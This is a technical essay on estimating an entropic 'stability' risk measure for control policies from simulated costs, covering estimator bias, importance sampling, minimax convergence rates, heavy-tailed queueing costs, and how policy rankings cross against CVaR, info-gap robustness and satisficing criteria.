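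The effective number gives a rough warning. It is too strict in that it depends on the variance of exp(λR). For normal costs, controlling that variance takes about exp(2I) runs, whereas the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis gives exp(I). *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) draws the same distinction. The number of draws needed to control the variance is set by the chi-squared divergence (here M(2λ)/M(λ)² − 1), but the average absolute error can be moderate with fewer. The effective number is also too lenient, because an analyst has to compute it from the sampled costs, and the weights are fairly even if the sample happens to contain no run with a very high cost. For this reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the variance in the sample.

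### The upward bias

The plug-in estimator overstates stability on average. For any fixed λ, the sample average of exp(λR) is unbiased, but its logarithm is biased low by Jensen's inequality. The estimator subtracts this logarithm, so the expression in braces is biased high. Maximizing over λ on the same sample raises the estimate further, because the maximum is at least as large as the value at the true λ.

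The average of the estimate is usually infinite, because there is nearly always a tiny probability that all n costs fall below y. The argument still works if the analyst caps λ at some value above the true one, since the average is then finite but still too high.

The bias is small when many runs count. *Planning under Noise with Neural Operators* gives the leading term for the logarithm of an average as s²/(2n·m²), where m is the true average and s² the variance of the terms. Adding the effect of choosing λ, a second-order expansion for normal costs gives a total of

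[2(1 + I) exp(2I) − 1] / (2n).

With 1,000 runs, the bias is 0.004 nats at a stability of 0.5 and 0.16 nats at a stability of 2. For normally distributed costs, the bias therefore overstates the difference in stability between a stable policy and a fragile one but doesn't reverse their order. With skewed costs, the order can change too, because a policy whose worst costs are rare may look stable if none of them occurred in the sample.

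Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, studied the same bias in estimates of a cost's entropic risk, (1/λ) ln E[exp(λR)], with λ fixed. Underestimating this risk means overstating stability. In one example, they modeled an insurer's losses with a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.4 and repeated the estimate 10,000 times for each sample size from 50 to 500. At high risk aversion (large λ), the estimates were clearly too low even with 500 samples. The highest λ they tested was 2, which the stability measure would use for a limit of about 4.6. That limit is less than twice the average loss, so this is not an extreme case. Tests on normal losses can look much better. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) reports rapid convergence in one such test, but how quickly the error shrinks depends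 heavily on λ.

### Smoothing the sampled costs

A kernel density estimate fills the gaps between the sampled costs by replacing each cost with a bell curve of standard deviation h, the bandwidth, and averaging the curves. In the June 2024 version of their paper, Namkoong and colleagues compared the plug-in estimator with a stability estimate computed from such a density, repeating each test 40 times.

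The first experiment used exponential costs with rates of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, a limit of 2, a bandwidth of 0.1 and sample sizes up to 40,000. The kernel version's error shrank much more slowly than the plug-in estimator's. The second experiment used simulated queueing costs for three scheduling policies, with a limit of 3,720.66, a bandwidth of 100 and up to 100,000 runs. The paper reports that the plug-in estimator did better in this experiment by "multiple orders of magnitude".

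Smoothing changes the measure too little to explain these gaps. Smoothing with a bell curve multiplies the average of exp(λR) by exp(λ²h²/2), which only subtracts λ²h²/2 from the expression in braces. For exponential costs with rate 1, the right λ is 0.5 and the subtracted term is 0.00125 nats, compared with a true stability of 0.307. For the queueing costs, the term should be well under 0.001 nats. The more likely cause of the errors is how the kernel version was computed, so the comparison is weak evidence against smoothing itself.

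A better reason to avoid smoothing is that the analyst's choice of bandwidth h would determine how stable the policy looks. When the limit y is above the highest sampled cost R_max, the kernel version stays finite, at roughly ln n + (y − R_max)²/(2h²). If y is 300 above R_max, the second term is 4.5 nats with a bandwidth of 100 and 18 nats with a bandwidth of 50.

### Simulating more of the expensive runs

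An analyst who controls the simulator can make runs with large R more common and then correct for the oversampling. This is importance sampling again, but now the analyst chooses the sampling distribution, called the proposal. For a queue, the proposal might have shorter gaps between arrivals and longer jobs. The analyst weights each run by ℓ, its probability density under P divided by its density under the proposal, and averages ℓ·exp(λR) instead of exp(λR).

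Importance sampling can greatly reduce the variance of the estimate. Suppose costs are exponential with rate 1 and the limit is 2, so that λ is 0.5 and the worst-case environment is an exponential distribution with rate 0.5. If the analyst samples from that distribution, the likelihood ratio ℓ is 2·exp(−R/2) and ℓ·exp(R/2) is exactly 2 in every run, so one run gives the correct average. Under plain sampling, the variance of exp(R/2) is infinite. The analyst won't know the best proposal beforehand, but a rough guess is good enough in this example, because any exponential proposal with a rate between 0.2 and 0.8 gives an effective sample size of at least 64% of the number of runs.

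Importance sampling also raises the ceiling. If a high-cost run has a factor ℓ of 0.001, the ceiling from that run is ln n + ln 1,000, which is 6.9 nats higher than before. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, the number of runs needed now depends on the divergence between the worst-case environment and the proposal, so the proposal should be as close to that environment as possible. One practical approach is to run a plain pilot simulation, see which arrivals and job lengths the tilt gives more weight, and shift the simulator's settings toward them.

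Long runs make this harder, because ℓ is a product with one factor for every altered random draw, and a product of thousands of factors can vary enormously. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of estimating the probability that a noisy simulated system ends up past a set level. Each trajectory in their first example used 4,000 random increments. They shifted the noise towards the most likely path to the event, which is the standard exponential tilt for such problems, and reduced the noise until the event had a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. The tilt did far better than direct simulation, but its relative error still grew as the noise shrank, in proportion to the noise strength raised to the power −1/4. Making the noise 16 times weaker therefore doubles the relative error, and the same precision takes four times as many runs.

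Li and colleagues stopped this growth with a control variate, a correlated quantity whose average they could calculate exactly. They reversed the growth by reshaping the proposal around the path. Both methods require gradients and a smooth boundary between trajectories that reach the level and those that don't. Neither applies directly to a scheduling policy, because it switches abruptly from one queue to another. Li and colleagues also repeat the standard warning that a badly chosen proposal can do worse than plain simulation and can even give an estimate with infinite variance.

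### Correcting the bias afterwards

If analysts have only a file of recorded costs and cannot run more simulations, they can only estimate the bias and subtract it. *Planning under Noise with Neural Operators* corrects the logarithm of the average by adding half the average's estimated relative variance. Applied to the stability measure, this corrects for the bias at a fixed λ but not for the bias from choosing λ. It also depends on the sample variance, which is too low when high-cost runs are missing from the sample. Sadana and colleagues tested several standard methods, including a correction twice as large. With 10,000 samples, that correction still clearly underestimated the risk in two of their three test problems. The ordinary bootstrap did too, because it redraws from the sampled costs and can never produce one higher than those already seen. Leave-one-out cross-validation overestimated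 the risk on average but underestimated it in more than 75% of the trials.

The method of Sadana and colleagues first fits a mixture of normal distributions to the costs. It then draws many artificial samples of the original size from the fit, computes the entropic risk of each, and compares these values with the exact risk of the fitted distribution. It uses the median shortfall as the correction. This correction was still too small with a conventional maximum-likelihood fit, because such a fit mainly describes ordinary costs. Sadana and colleagues therefore tried two other fits. One adjusts the mixture until artificial batches reproduce the spread of entropic risk across batches of the real data, which greatly reduced the bias in their tests. The other matches the highest cost in each batch and tended to overestimate the risk, which makes a stability estimate more cautious.

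Sadana and colleagues worked with a fixed λ. To adapt their method, an analyst could compute the full stability estimate on each artificial sample, compare it with the exact stability of the fitted distribution, and subtract the median excess. The method's theory requires E[exp(tR)] to be finite for t somewhat beyond 2λ. Exponentially distributed costs fail this condition once the limit reaches twice the average cost. A mixture of normal distributions also has a thinner tail than an exponential distribution, however well it matches the recorded costs, so the corrected estimate could still be too high when costs are exponential.

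## How many runs are needed, and why rare costs matter

How quickly more runs reduce the plug-in estimator's error depends on how likely very high costs are. For many kinds of cost, the average of exp(λR) is finite only when λ is below a boundary called the abscissa of convergence, which Namkoong and colleagues write as σ. For an exponential or gamma cost, σ is the rate parameter. The probability of a cost above r falls roughly like exp(−σr), so once λ reaches σ, it falls too slowly to offset the growth of exp(λr). A larger σ means a lighter tail, so very high costs are less likely.

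*Exponential Tail Bounds on Queues* (2023) derives a boundary of this kind for a queue with several identical servers, random arrivals and exponential service times. Given that someone is waiting, the exponential average of the number waiting is finite only for λ below ln(1/load), where the load is the fraction of service capacity that the arrivals use. The boundary is 0.105 at a load of 90% and 0.051 at 95%.

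### The best achievable rate

Namkoong and colleagues asked how well any estimator of stability could do, including ones nobody has thought of. They fix σ and consider non-negative costs with "Gamma-like" tails. Roughly, these tails are no heavier than that of an exponential cost with rate σ and no lighter than that of a gamma cost with the same rate and a shape α below 1. Formally, there are three conditions:

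1. The average of exp(σR) is infinite.
2. For λ below σ, the average of exp(λR) is at most σ/(σ − λ), its value for the exponential cost, and the average cost is at most 1/σ.
3. The λ that solves the dual formula is at most σ − α/y, its value for the gamma cost.

Each estimator has some distribution in this class on which its typical error is largest. The minimax error is the smallest value that any estimator can achieve for this largest error. With n runs, it shrinks in proportion to

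n^(−min(1/2, α/(σy))),

apart from powers of ln n, and the plug-in estimator achieves this rate. The December 2022 version covers α between 1/2 and 1. The June 2024 version extends the guarantee for the plug-in estimator to every α below 1, but its proof that no estimator can do better still needs α above 1/2.

The rate becomes very slow at high limits. The table uses α = 0.75 and σ = 1, and its last column is for the gamma cost itself, which averages 0.75.

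| Limit y | Limit divided by average | Error shrinks like | Runs needed to halve the error | Worst-case runs above the highest of 100,000 simulated costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many | 0.06% |
| 3 | 4 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as many | 4% |
| 6 | 8 | n^(−1/8) | 256 times as many | 18% |

For a gamma cost, the average is α/σ, so the exponent α/(σy) is the average divided by the limit. When the limit is more than twice the average, halving the error takes 2^(limit/average) times as many runs.

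### Why the rate changes at twice the average

The plug-in estimator depends on the sample average of exp(λR), whose error shrinks like n^(−1/2) if exp(λR) has a finite second moment. This moment is M(2λ), which is finite only if 2λ is below σ. For a gamma cost, λ equals σ − α/y, so the second moment becomes infinite when y reaches 2α/σ, twice the average cost.

Beyond that point, the run with the highest cost dominates the error. The highest of n costs is about ln(n)/σ, so the exponential term for that run is about n^(λ/σ). Dividing by n gives its contribution to the average, n^(λ/σ − 1), or n^(−α/(σy)). This is also roughly the probability that a run in the worst-case environment has a higher cost than every simulated run, shown in the last column of the table. At a limit of 6, about 18% of runs in the worst-case environment have costs higher than any the simulator has produced.

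Rohwer and colleagues saw the change in a simulation where they drew 1,000 exponential costs with an average of 1 and repeated this 200 times. The estimated curve was almost indistinguishable from the true one up to a limit of 2, but above that the error bars became very large. Namkoong and colleagues ran an experiment with three exponential costs. In theory, halving the error takes 4.6 times as many runs for the cost with the highest rate and 4 times as many for the other two, so their experiment barely enters the slow regime.

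### Costs that add up over many jobs

The class is awkward for control policies because its average cost cannot exceed 1/σ, while a run's total cost is usually the sum of many smaller costs. If a run has 50 jobs with independent exponential costs of rate 1, its total cost has a gamma distribution with shape 50 and average 50, which is far outside the class.

The June 2024 version widens the class to include gamma costs with any shape from α up to a chosen whole number m, and finds the same rate. With m = 50 and a limit of 75, the exponent is 0.75/75 = 0.01, so halving the error would take 2^100 times as many runs. This rate holds for the worst member of the class, a gamma cost with an average of 0.75, for which a limit of 75 is extremely high. It is far too pessimistic for the 50-job total, where λ is only a third of σ, so the error eventually shrinks like n^(−1/2).

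An analyst should therefore look at λ/σ for their policy. For a fixed distribution, the exponent is 1/2 if λ/σ is below 1/2 and 1 − λ/σ if it is above. Namkoong and colleagues credit this result to a 1989 paper by Andrey Feuerverger.

Even a good exponent can come with a very large constant. While the second moment is finite, the standard error of the estimate is about

√[(M(2λ)/M(λ)² − 1)/n],

since a small relative error in the average of exp(λR) changes the estimate by the same amount, and the choice of λ has only a second-order effect. For the 50-job total, M(2λ)/M(λ)² is (4/3)^50, or about 1.8 million. With 100,000 runs the formula gives a standard error of about 4 nats, when the true stability is 4.7. The square-root rate is correct here, but it starts to describe the errors only after several million runs.

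### Why no estimator can do better

The proof of the lower bound constructs two distributions that n runs can hardly tell apart but whose stabilities differ. It works as follows.

1. Choose a cost x₀ of about ln(n)/σ, which is near the highest cost that n runs normally contain.
2. Let the first distribution be a gamma with rate σ and a shape slightly above α.
3. Let the second have the same density up to x₀. Above x₀, give it the same total probability but a density proportional to exp(−σr)/r, which falls slightly faster.
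4. The KL divergence between the two is at most about 1/n per run, so n runs together give only about one nat of evidence. Any test will pick the wrong distribution with a substantial probability.
5. The factor exp(λR) greatly magnifies the region above x₀, so the two stabilities differ by about n^(−α/(σy)), apart from powers of ln n.

An estimator that was accurate for both distributions could be used to tell them apart, which step 4 rules out. So every estimator has a substantial probability of being wrong by half the difference or more for at least one of them. When y is below 2α/σ, the proof uses two distributions whose rates for ordinary costs differ by a fraction of about 1/√n, which gives the square-root rate.

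The argument proves the exponent but gives no useful error bar. For α = 0.75, σ = 1 and y = 3, the theorem applies only with about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ runs or more, and at that number it guarantees an error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats with a probability of at least a quarter. The upper bound for the plug-in estimator is also impractical because it has an unspecified constant and a factor of (3 ln n)^2.5, which is about 7,000 for n = 100,000 runs.

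### When σ is unknown

The theorem takes σ as fixed, but σ is very hard to estimate from costs. Suppose one tail falls like exp(−σr) and another like exp(−σ(1 − 1/ln n)r). These expressions differ only by a factor of e, about 2.7, at r = ln(n)/σ, which is near the highest of n costs. Namkoong and colleagues state without proof that if the class contains two such distributions, no estimator's expected error can shrink faster than 1/ln n. Halving the error would then mean squaring the number of runs, for instance from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

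This claim seems too broad. The plug-in estimator never uses σ, so its guarantee still holds when the analyst doesn't know σ. If σ could be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 and the other conditions hold, the error still shrinks as a power of n, at the rate for σ = 1.1.

The logarithmic rate does apply when the best λ is σ itself. For example, if the cost has a density proportional to exp(−r)/(1 + r)³, then σ is 1, and even the strongest possible tilt, λ = 1, raises the average cost only to 1. For any limit above 1, the stability is therefore σy − ln M(σ), so an error in σ directly causes an error in the stability estimate.

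### Light tails

If M(λ) is finite for every λ, as it is for normally distributed costs and for any cost with an upper limit, σ is infinite and the square-root rate applies again. The June 2024 version proves this in both directions if λ stays below a fixed bound.

This is consistent with the formula α/(σy), in which a larger σ makes estimation harder, because y stays fixed in that formula. A larger σ then lowers the average cost and puts the limit further out in the tail. Light-tailed costs have the same difficulty, but it affects the constant in the error instead of the exponent of n. For normal costs, the standard error is √[(exp(2I) − 1)/n], where n is the number of runs and I is the true stability. A standard error of 0.05 nats takes about 700 runs at a stability of 0.5 nats, 21,000 at 2 nats and 1.2 million at 4 nats.

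*A basic introduction to large deviations* (2011) also notes that, for normal variables, the central part of the curve converges quickly but the tails need large samples. Rohwer and colleagues find that the range of usable λ for normal costs grows only in proportion to √(ln n), so going from 1,000 runs to 1,000,000 widens it by about 41%. In their test on costs of 0 or 1, 20 draws gave an accurate curve, but a cost of 1 had a probability of 40%. Estimating the curve for a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs would take far more than 20 runs.

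### When the true stability is zero

The theorem also does not cover costs with tails heavier than exponential, such as lognormal costs. Their true stability is zero at every limit above the average, but the plug-in estimator still returns a positive number because the average of exp(λR) over a finite sample is always finite.

Such costs arise easily in queues. In the example of a server that can finish 10 jobs an hour when 9 arrive, the time a job spends in the system is exponentially distributed with an average of 1 hour. Suppose each job is a run and its cost is the square of that time, perhaps because customers lose patience as they wait. Then the average cost is 2, and the probability of a cost above r is exp(−√r). Let the limit be 4.

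One way to raise the average to 4 is to make costs above some level r more likely, while leaving their relative probabilities unchanged.

| Level r | Probability of a cost above r, before | After | Shift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7% | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.02% | 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 0.0002% | 0.002 |

Raising the average by 2 requires adding about 2/r to the probability of the rare cost. This multiplies that probability by a factor whose logarithm is about √r, so the size of the shift is about (2/r) × √r = 2/√r, which approaches zero as r increases.

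A simulation would not reveal this. Among 100,000 jobs, the highest cost is typically about (ln 100,000)², or 133. Moving about 1.5% of the probability onto that job doubles the average cost, which is a shift of about 0.10 nats. The exponential tilt needs a smaller shift because it also adds weight to the other high-cost jobs, so the plug-in estimate would typically be about 0.05 nats. A trillion jobs would lower it only to about 0.04. An analyst who doubled the number of runs to check for convergence would see almost no change and might conclude that the estimate had settled.

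Duffy and Williamson's convergence theorem guarantees that the estimate approaches zero even here, but not how fast. They also prove that the chance of certain large errors falls exponentially with the number of runs, but the exponent can be zero for functions other than the true one, which weakens this result. For costs whose tails follow a power law, Rohwer and colleagues say that the estimator of ln M(λ) converges only at λ = 0.

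Fixing the size of the shift does not avoid the problem. If M(θ) is infinite for every positive θ, then so is (ρ + ln M(θ))/θ in the formula for the worst-case mean cost. The worst-case mean cost is therefore infinite for any shift size ρ above zero, although its estimate from a sample is always finite. This happens because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a probability increases. A user who finds it absurd to count a shift that raises a probability from 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to 0.02% has a reason to restrict the allowed shifts or measure their size differently.

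### What a finite horizon does

In the queueing experiment of Namkoong and colleagues, a job that spends time x in the system costs x², 3x² or 6x², depending on its type. Each run lasts 100 time units, so no job can cost more than 6 × 100² = 60,000. The number of jobs has no upper limit, but the probability of more than n arrivals falls faster than exponentially as n grows. M(λ) is therefore finite for every λ, and in theory the square-root rate applies.

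The horizon makes the true stability positive, but the stability then depends on the horizon chosen. In the single-server example, capping each job's time in the system gives the following stabilities at a limit of 4.

| Longest possible time in the system | Highest possible cost | True stability in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 400 | 0.045 |
| 50 hours | 2,500 | 0.029 |
| 100 hours | 10,000 | 0.017 |
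| No maximum | None | 0 |

With 100,000 simulated jobs, the estimate would be about 0.05 nats in all four cases, because the longest simulated time is only about 11.5 hours and the cut-off almost never applies. With the 100-hour cut-off, the square-root rate would appear only once the sample contained times near 100 hours, which have a probability of about exp(−100).

Rohwer and colleagues discuss a similar cap, the limited range of a measuring device, and argue that a quantity should still count as unbounded if a better device could extend the range. A horizon can be a real limit, however. For example, a clinic that sends everyone home at closing time has a true maximum wait. But if the analyst chose the horizon only to save computing time, the cap is an artefact and so is the positive stability.

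Linear waiting costs can also have heavy tails if a run has no fixed end. Suppose each run lasts until the queue is empty. The probability that the queue keeps growing for t hours is roughly exp(−ct) for some constant c, and the total waiting cost is then proportional to t². The probability of a total cost above r therefore falls only like exp(−c′√r), for another constant c′, as it does with quadratic costs.

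The simulated costs cannot show which kind of tail a policy has, so the analyst has to work it out from the simulator's inputs. For a single server that takes jobs in order of arrival, Duffy and Williamson describe Loynes' exponent, the rate at which the probability of a long wait falls as the wait gets longer. Let S be the length of a job and A the gap between two arrivals. The exponent is the largest θ for which the average of exp(θ(S − A)) is at most 1. With 10 services and 9 arrivals an hour, that average is 10/(10 − θ) × 9/(9 + θ), which equals 1 at θ = 1 per hour. The analyst can therefore conclude, without any simulated runs, that σ is 1 if a job's cost is its waiting time in hours, and that the stability without a horizon is zero if the cost is the square of that time.

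## How the cost threshold changes which policy ranks first

Suppose two policies have normally distributed costs, and we run enough simulations to make sampling error negligible. Policy C has a mean cost of 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and policy D has a mean cost of 110 with a standard deviation of 20. Which policy is more stable depends on the cost limit.

| Limit y | Stability of C, in nats | Stability of D, in nats | More stable |
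|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.222 | 0.125 | C |
| 130 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 150 | 1.39 | 2.0 | D |

Stability for normal costs depends only on how many standard deviations separate the average from the limit, so the policies tie where that number is the same for both:

(y − 100)/30 = (y − 110)/20.

Multiplying out gives 20y − 2,000 = 30y − 3,300, so y = 130. With averages μ_C and μ_D and standard deviations s_C and s_D, the crossing point is

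y = (μ_D s_C − μ_C s_D) / (s_C − s_D).

The cost threshold at which two policies swap ranks lies above both of their average costs only if the policy with the lower average has the larger standard deviation. Otherwise, the policy with the lower average is more stable at every threshold above both averages.

C ranks first at low limits because its average cost is lower. A limit of 120 is 20 units above C's average and only 10 above D's, which more than makes up for C's wider spread. At 150 the gaps are 50 and 40, and the difference no longer makes up for the spread, so D ranks first. Costs with other distributions behave similarly. When the limit is just above both averages, the policy with the lower average ranks first because the limit barely exceeds its rival's average. At higher limits, the upper tails determine the ranking, and the curves may cross more than once. They never cross if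 one policy has the smaller average of exp(λR) for every positive λ, as it does when it costs less than its rival in every run.

Fixing the size of the shift doesn't prevent the reversal. For normal costs, the worst-case mean cost at ρ nats is μ + s√(2ρ).

| Size of shift, in nats | Worst-case mean cost of C | Worst-case mean cost of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 113.4 | 118.9 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 130 |
| 1 | 142.4 | 138.3 |

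Ranked by worst-case mean cost, the two policies switch order at 0.5 nats, which is the stability both have at a cost limit of 130. The switch must happen there because worst-case mean cost is the inverse of the stability measure.

### Three policies for one queue

In a queueing experiment, Namkoong and colleagues compare three scheduling policies for one server and three types of job. Waiting costs are quadratic, and each run covers 100 time units. Service times are exponential, and the gaps between arrivals combine an exponential variable with the absolute value of a normal one, in equal parts and with equal means. Each type of job takes up roughly a quarter of the server's capacity. They ran each policy 100,000 times with constant arrival and service rates.

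The generalized cμ rule adapts the cμ rule to costs that grow faster the longer a job waits. For each job type, it multiplies the service rate by the rate at which the oldest job's cost is growing, then serves the type with the largest product. The costs after a time x in the system are x², 3x² and 6x², so they grow at rates 2x, 6x and 12x. The rule needs no information about arrivals, but it is known to be optimal only in the limit of a very busy server.

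The deep Q-network learns by trial and error to estimate the long-run reward of serving each queue, and the policy picks the queue with the highest estimate. The network is tiny, with 63 adjustable parameters in layers of 6, 4, 4 and 3 units. The reward penalizes the ages of the oldest jobs, weighted 1, 3 and 6, and deducts a million for choosing an empty queue. Training lasted 40 episodes of 30,000 decisions, but in the first 20 the program chose at random and did not update the network. If any queue holds more than 10 jobs, the policy ignores the network and serves jobs in order of arrival.

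The benchmark, first-in-first-out, always serves jobs in order of arrival. Both versions of the paper give results at the same limit, 3,720.66.

| Policy | Average cost, 2022 version | Stability, 2022 version | Average cost, 2024 version | Stability, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized cμ rule | 1,903.76 | 0.236 | 1,928.72 | 0.212 |
| Deep Q-network | 1,868.76 | 0.225 | 1,861.79 | 0.157 |
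| First-in-first-out | 2,337.03 | 0.108 | 2,345.53 | 0.039 |

In both versions, the Q-network has the lowest average cost and the cμ rule has the highest stability. The size of the cμ rule's lead is much less certain, at 0.011 nats in the December 2022 version and 0.055 in the June 2024 version. Average costs changed by at most 1.3% between versions, but stability fell by 10% for the cμ rule, 30% for the Q-network and 64% for first-in-first-out. The stability measure depends only on the distribution of costs, so either the simulated costs had a different upper tail or the calculation changed. The appendices don't show which. Namkoong and colleagues describe the same network and training settings in both versions and don't explain the new numbers.

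Sampling error may also be larger than one would expect from 100,000 runs. In the June 2024 version, Namkoong and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the estimator's mean squared error at this limit, on an axis whose lowest mark is −7. If these are natural logarithms, as the theoretical error in their exponential experiment implies, the typical error was about 0.02 nats or more even at the largest sample size. An error of that size for each policy would be much larger than the 2022 lead.

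The Q-network policy's lower stability may be due as much to its fallback rule as to the network. The highest-cost runs are probably those with long queues, and in those runs the policy often acts as first-in-first-out, the least stable of the three policies.

### A reversal just above the average costs

Namkoong and colleagues describe the limit of 3,720.66 as twice the Q-network's average cost, which is approximately right. A limit this high gives the Q-network very little advantage, although they say it unfairly favours that policy because its average is the lowest. In the 2024 version, the Q-network's average is 1,859 below the limit and the cμ rule's is 1,792 below, so the Q-network's margin is less than 4% larger.

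The Q-network ranks first when the limit is much lower. At a limit of 1,928.72, which equals the cμ rule's average cost, the cμ rule has a stability of exactly zero. The Q-network's average cost is 67 units below that limit, so its stability is positive. The figures in the 2022 version imply the same reversal at a limit of 1,903.76.

Both curves are continuous, so they must cross somewhere between 1,928.72 and 3,720.66. The plot in the 2024 version covers only limits from 3,000 to 4,000. Namkoong and colleagues report that the cμ rule is more stable across that range and that its lead grows as the limit rises, so the crossing should be below 3,000. If each curve had the shape of the normal formula and passed through its published value, they would cross at a limit of about 2,260 and a stability of 0.007 nats. Queueing costs are skewed, so this is only a rough estimate. Still, for a user who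 could tolerate an average cost only 5% or 10% above the Q-network's, the Q-network is probably more stable.

### Does the measure rank policies more consistently than its rivals?

The June 2024 version adds a comparison with CVaR and the worst-case mean cost. Namkoong and colleagues call their measure "better at differentiating the risk for different policies" and object that the other two measures' rankings depend on the chosen percentile or radius.

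This objection can't favour the stability measure over the worst-case mean cost. If two policies' worst-case mean costs cross at some radius, their stability curves cross at the cost threshold equal to that shared cost. If the worst-case ranking changes but the stability ranking seems constant, the stability plot omits the threshold at which the stability ranking changes.

The CVaR plot covers much larger distribution shifts than the stability plot. The plotted stability values reach only about 0.25 nats. The CVaR plot runs from roughly the 60th to the 90th percentile, which corresponds to shifts from 0.92 nats, where only the worst 40% of runs recur, to 2.3 nats, where only the worst 10% recur. The plot of worst-case mean cost covers shifts from 0.001 to 1 nat.

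CVaR is not the inverse of the stability measure, so its crossings can occur at different costs. For policies C and D, however, the crossing is at a cost of 130 under both measures. CVaR ranks C first when it averages over more than the worst 38% of runs and D first when it averages over fewer. One could also invert CVaR by fixing a cost limit and finding the fraction of worst runs whose average cost equals that limit. Over a narrow range of limits, this inverted measure might look as consistent as the stability measure does between 3,000 and 4,000.

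A second experiment, on models that predict whether a low-income person has recently visited a doctor, doesn't support the claim either. CVaR and the worst-case mean cost ranked the models poorly when Namkoong and colleagues applied them to cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily. But the stability measure used a different cost, the estimated error rate for people with given characteristics. Namkoong and colleagues report that the other two measures also ranked the models correctly when applied to that cost. They conclude that the choice of cost matters. That seems right, and here it matters more than the choice among the three measures.

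### Why it can still be better to fix a cost

A user choosing between C and D needs to know either whether the limit is above 130 or whether the shifts to worry about are larger than 0.5 nats. Someone with a budget of 120 per run can choose C, but would struggle to say whether next year's arrivals will be within 0.5 nats of the simulator's. Namkoong and colleagues' case for fixing a cost therefore still holds, even though both measures have the same crossing.

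Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, make a similar case to people who optimize decisions against a worst-case distribution. In theory, they can choose a radius large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence. Long and colleagues expect the available bounds to be too loose for this, so in practice people try several radii and keep the one that does best on held-out data. This is difficult with few data, and it helps little against a future shift because held-out data from the old environment shows only which radius works there. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) repeats the complaint about radii and recommends a reference value that users can read as an anticipated cost.

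The advantage depends on where the limit comes from. A contract or budget sets the limit independently of the simulations. If the limit is instead a multiple of some candidate's average cost, choosing the multiple is a modeling decision much like choosing a radius, and the simulations can't determine which multiple is right. Long and colleagues suggest setting the target as a multiple of the lowest average cost achievable on past data, so that settings are comparable across problems. In the queueing study, the Q-network ranks first when the limit is 1.03 times its average cost, but the cμ rule ranks first when the limit is twice the Q-network's average cost.

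### Crossing curves in info-gap theory

Info-gap decision theory is a method for making decisions when there are no reliable probabilities. Its robustness function gives the largest error in the analyst's model at which the outcome is still sure to meet a requirement. Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, applies it to monetary policy, where a central bank might want to keep the output gap (how far output is above its sustainable level) below some limit. With a linear model, the robustness of a policy is

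(limit − estimated outcome) / sensitivity,

where sensitivity is how fast the worst outcome rises as the allowed error grows. If the standard deviation of cost takes the place of sensitivity, this is the number of standard deviations between the average and the limit. It therefore ranks C and D exactly as the stability measure does. Ben-Haim also proves that two robustness curves cross at a positive robustness if and only if the option with the better estimate is more sensitive to error, which is the condition derived above for normal costs.

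He points out that one of the two policies may be much more aggressive than the other. A small change in the requirement near the crossing can then greatly change what the decision maker does.

Ben-Haim contrasts this approach with minimizing the worst outcome. An analyst who believes the environment can shift by up to 1 nat, and who minimizes the worst-case mean cost, would choose D, at 138.3 against 142.4 for C. An analyst with a cost limit of 120 would choose C, because C stays within the limit for shifts of up to 0.222 nats and D only up to 0.125. Ben-Haim defends the second choice by arguing that the largest possible error is usually what the analyst knows least about. However, this choice gives a higher mean cost if the shift turns out to be large. He also concedes that robustness does not measure how wrong the model is. For example, C's stability of 0.222 nats does not make a shift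 of 0.3 nats any less likely.

Ben-Haim shows that, under some conditions, the more robust option is also more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. One such condition is that subtracting the estimate from each option's outcome and dividing by its sensitivity gives the same distribution for every option. Normally distributed costs satisfy this condition. The probability that a single run stays within 120 is 75% for C and 69% for D, and the probability that it stays within 150 is 95% for C and 98% for D.

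The policy with the higher stability may not be the one that stays within the cost limit more often if the two cost distributions have different shapes. Suppose two policies both have an average daily cost of 15. The first costs 10 on 90% of days and 60 on the rest, while the second has normally distributed costs with a standard deviation of 10. The first stays within a limit of 20 on 90% of days and the second on only 69%, but the first has a stability of 0.044 nats at that limit, compared with 0.125 for the second. A user whose contract is based on the number of days over the limit should therefore not rank policies by the stability of their average cost. Setting R to 1 on days over the limit and 0 otherwise would match the contract more closely.

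### Satisficing and fragility

Satisficing, an idea associated with the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. In 2009, David Brown and Melvyn Sim developed a class of satisficing measures, which score an option by the strictest risk test it can pass while still meeting a target. The stability measure I_y has this form. A policy passes the test of strictness ρ if no shift smaller than ρ nats raises its average cost to y, and I_y is the largest ρ for which the policy passes.

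Long and colleagues place their own criterion, fragility, in the same class. It is the smallest number k for which

E_Q[R] − y ≤ k × (distance of Q from P)

holds for every distribution Q. This criterion lets the average cost exceed the target after a shift, but only in proportion to the size of the shift. Long and colleagues mostly use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Using KL divergence instead makes fragility easier to compare with stability.

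With KL divergence, the bound behind the worst-case mean cost gives

E_Q[R] − k·D(Q‖P) ≤ k ln M(1/k),

with equality when Q is the exponential tilt of strength 1/k. So k satisfies the definition if and only if k ln M(1/k) ≤ y. For normal costs, the left-hand side is μ + s²/(2k), and the smallest k is

k = s² / (2(y − μ)).

In general, the k that solves k ln M(1/k) = y is the riskiness index that Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano proposed in 2008, applied to the limit minus the cost. Long and colleagues discuss how that index relates to fragility.

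| Limit y | Stability of C | Stability of D | Fragility of C | Fragility of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 30 | 40 |
| 120 | 0.222 | 0.125 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 130 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 10 |

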